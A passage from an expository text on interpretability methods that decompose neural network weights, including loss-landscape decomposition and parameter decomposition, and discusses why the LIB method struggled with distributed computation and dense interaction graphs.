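Other methods have used local derivatives to find useful directions. The Jacobian lens's directions are computed this way, yet large swaps along them changed Claude's answers as expected from the directions' labels. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, used local gradients to divide up a network's weights.

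For each input, they measure how far the network's output is from its output on another, randomly chosen input. They then take the gradient of this distance $D$ with respect to the weights $W$ and learn two matrices that satisfy

$$\nabla_W D \approx V^{\text{out}}\, \Lambda\, V^{\text{in}}\, \nabla_W D .$$

$V^{\text{in}}$ converts the gradient into scores for a set of weight directions, $\Lambda$ keeps only the largest scores, and $V^{\text{out}}$ rebuilds the gradient from them. Each direction, called a subnetwork, is a coordinated change to many weights. Like LIB, the method starts from the idea of redundant weights, but each input needs only a few of the directions.

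Chrisman and colleagues tested a network that squared five numbers, using four hidden layers of ten GELU neurons each. The method found a separate subnetwork for each number, though it reconstructed the gradients with an error of 32 per cent. When they moved the weights along one subnetwork at a time, the matching output changed a great deal, while the others changed little until the weights had moved a long way. Local gradients therefore predicted the effects of large weight changes fairly well, at least in this tiny network.

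Chrisman and colleagues also divided one attention block of TinyStories-8M, a larger relative of TinyStories-1M, into 100 subnetworks. One had its largest effects after "Thank" and strongly influenced the probability of "you". Another did the same for "a" after "Once upon". They judged most of the 100 to be interpretable.

The reconstruction error was 40 per cent, and Chrisman and colleagues describe their results as primarily qualitative. They also inspected only the texts that each subnetwork affected most, so their labels could be misleading, as they were for LIB's direction 109. Still, the experiment suggests that gradients can reveal nameable structure despite the nonlinearity of attention. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that gradients work because large models have more parameters than they need, and warn that some circuits may be too nonlinear for the method.

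### Computation spread over heads and layers

LIB finds axes for one layer at a time and draws edges only between neighbouring layers. A model might divide a single computation among several attention heads or layers, in which case no one edge would represent all of it.

Splitting a computation among attention heads shouldn't cause much difficulty for LIB, because LIB treats an attention layer as a single function and an edge across the layer includes every head's contribution. Splitting it among layers is a bigger problem. If the third and seventh layers each supplied half of a feature, the graph would show two partial contributions with several layers of copying between them, and a search for modules might not connect them. But the residual stream after the seventh layer would still contain a direction for the complete feature. Distributed computation is therefore a better explanation for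 a confusing graph than for basis directions that are hard to interpret.

The LIB team's next line of research was designed to handle distributed computation. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all the weights of a network as one long vector $\theta$ and writes it as a sum of components,

$$\theta \approx \sum_c P_c .$$

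One component can include weights from any number of heads and layers. Training aims for components that add up to the original weights and are each simple, which in practice means that their matrices have low rank. It also aims to need as few components as possible for any one input. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, then runs the network with only the most important ones and adjusts them to reproduce the original output.

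One experiment used a network that computed $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$ separately for 100 inputs. It had only 50 neurons, split equally between two layers. The method found components for the individual functions, and these components used neurons in both layers, much like the original network. The separation was less clean than in a version with all 50 neurons in one layer, because more components handled two functions. Braun and colleagues considered the method suitable only for toy models, because it needed too much computation and was sensitive to its settings.

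These two networks would also make a good test for LIB. Their residual streams have 1,000 dimensions, so a basis could have an axis for each of the 100 features. If LIB found the features in the one-layer network but not in the two-layer one, the division between layers would be the cause. The features would need unequal strengths, however, because LIB can't separate directions with equal eigenvalues.

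### Dividing the weights of a language model

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues used adversarial parameter decomposition to extend the approach to a whole language model. The model has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings, and its residual stream has 768 dimensions, as in GPT2-small.

The method writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta ,$$

where each piece $u_c v_c^\top$ responds to one input direction, $v_c$, and writes to one output direction, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. There may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can represent computations on features in superposition.

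A second network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each piece for each token, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a number between $g_c$ and 1, so a piece with importance 1 is unchanged, while a piece with importance 0 can be scaled down by any amount or removed. The output should stay nearly the same for every combination of these numbers. The training tries random combinations and also searches for the one that changes the output most, which is why the method is called adversarial.

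Testing many combinations matters because two pieces can cancel each other out. If one raises an output by 5 and the other lowers it by 5, removing both changes nothing, so someone who always removed them together would wrongly conclude that both are unimportant. Removing only one changes the output by 5, which reveals its effect.

The method could use 38,912 pieces across the model's 24 matrices but kept only about 10,000 in use, fewer than the matrices' combined maximum rank of $24 \times 768 = 18{,}432$. In separate runs with between half and four times the capacity, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a slightly different count. The number of pieces in use therefore seems to depend less on the researchers' choice of size than the number of directions in a sparse autoencoder does. It doesn't measure how many features the activations hold, because a piece is a step in the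 computation and several features may use the same step.

The attention pieces often spanned multiple heads. In the second of the four layers, this was true of every query and key piece, the pieces that determine where a head attends. One query piece and one key piece, both important on more than 96 per cent of tokens, together directed attention to recent tokens. Removing that query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect.

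Other computations were spread across fewer heads. For example, a query piece for verbs such as "is" worked with a key piece for "it", mainly in one head and less in a second. A researcher who studied one head at a time would miss some of the spreading. LIB doesn't study heads separately, so this spreading explains the difficulties of head-by-head analysis better than it explains LIB's.

The pieces are about as easy to interpret as the features of a transcoder, a competing method that imitates an MLP layer using a large set of rarely active features. Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several passages that activated a piece or a transcoder feature and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. The pieces scored about as well as standard transcoder features once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. The pieces scored better than the features of transcoders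 trained to preserve the final output of the model under study.

The comparison favoured the pieces more when the researchers replaced all four MLP layers. For a given number of active parts, counted in any of three ways, the pieces preserved the model's predictions better than standard transcoders did. However, the researchers had trained the pieces to preserve the final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations. When they trained both methods on the same objectives, the pieces no longer had a consistent lead, though their performance depended less on the training objective than the transcoders' did.

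The decomposition also loses some of the model's ability. The original model's loss was 2.71. With all the pieces switched on and the remainder removed, the loss was 2.72, but with only the important pieces it rose to between 2.94 and 3.02. The original model had reached that loss after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. The decomposition withstood a short search for damaging combinations of pieces, but a search eight times as long found combinations that changed the output drastically.

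We can't tell from the new method's partial success whether distributed computation caused LIB's failure, because the method also lets each token use a small selection of pieces and doesn't require a basis. Either change could explain the improvement.

### Too many interactions to read

In the ablation tests, GPT2-small kept tens of thousands of edges between two layers, compared with 25 in the image classifier and 133 across attention in one modular addition network. The comparison is rough because the tolerances differed and because LIB joins parallel parts of a transformer into one vector, which makes some layers wider than the residual stream.

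Greater width explains only part of the difference. GPT2-small has 36 times as many possible edges between two layers as the modular addition network. A larger share of them also remained, 5 to 20 per cent compared with 0.8 per cent across attention in the modular addition network, which multiplies the count by another 6 to 25. If only 0.8 per cent had remained in GPT2-small, there would be about 4,800 edges between two layers. That graph would be too large to take in at a glance, but each direction would have about six inputs, few enough to study one direction at a time.

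TinyStories-1M has fewer possible edges between two layers than the modular addition network, so the number of possible interactions can't be why LIB found no modules in TinyStories-1M.

The number of edges that remain depends partly on the choice of axes, so a dense graph may mean that the model's computation is complicated or that the axes are wrong. Suppose that each of 768 features affects exactly one feature in the next layer. With the right axes, the graph has 768 edges. After a random rotation of the input axes, almost all of the 589,824 possible edges have some weight. A baseline of randomly rotated axes wouldn't settle which explanation is correct, because it can't show how sparse the best possible description is.

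Larger sets of directions can make this problem worse. Braun and colleagues point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a larger sparse autoencoder may split one feature into several, each with its own connections, even if the layer does something very simple.

Parameter decomposition gives a different way to count. In the 67-million-parameter model, an average token needed 205 of the roughly 10,000 pieces, or about 2 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues also looked at a single prediction, the word "her" in "The princess lost her crown", to which the original model gave a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of pieces that would still predict "her" when the other pieces were partly or wholly switched on in damaging combinations, and found a set of 150.

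When the researchers dropped that requirement and switched everything else off, six pieces were enough. These formed two short paths, one carrying the fact that a princess is female and the other suggesting a pronoun after "lost". With only these six pieces on, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when the researchers switched other pieces back on in a damaging combination. The six pieces could produce the answer, but other pieces had been suppressing competing answers.

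So even a simple prediction may involve many parts of a language model, and the density of LIB's graph may partly reflect the model itself. There is some evidence that the parts don't all affect one another. Bushnaq and colleagues estimated which pieces strongly influence the same MLP neurons on the same tokens. In the first layer, most pairs overlapped little, and many of the large overlaps involved groups of related pieces or a few pieces that overlapped with nearly all the others. They expected something like this, because unrelated computations that share neurons would otherwise interfere with each other. But they call the measure crude, and the second layer had many more overlaps.

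The princess example also casts doubt on LIB's own edge counts. The ablation test removes all the weakest edges together and checks whether the network still performs well, much as the researchers did to find the six pieces. This can miss edges whose effects cancel, so the image classifier may use more than the 25 edges counted. Researchers could repeat the test on all four kinds of network while searching for combinations of restored edges that damage performance. If the small networks then needed many more edges and GPT2-small needed only a few more, the original test would have caused part of the gap between them.
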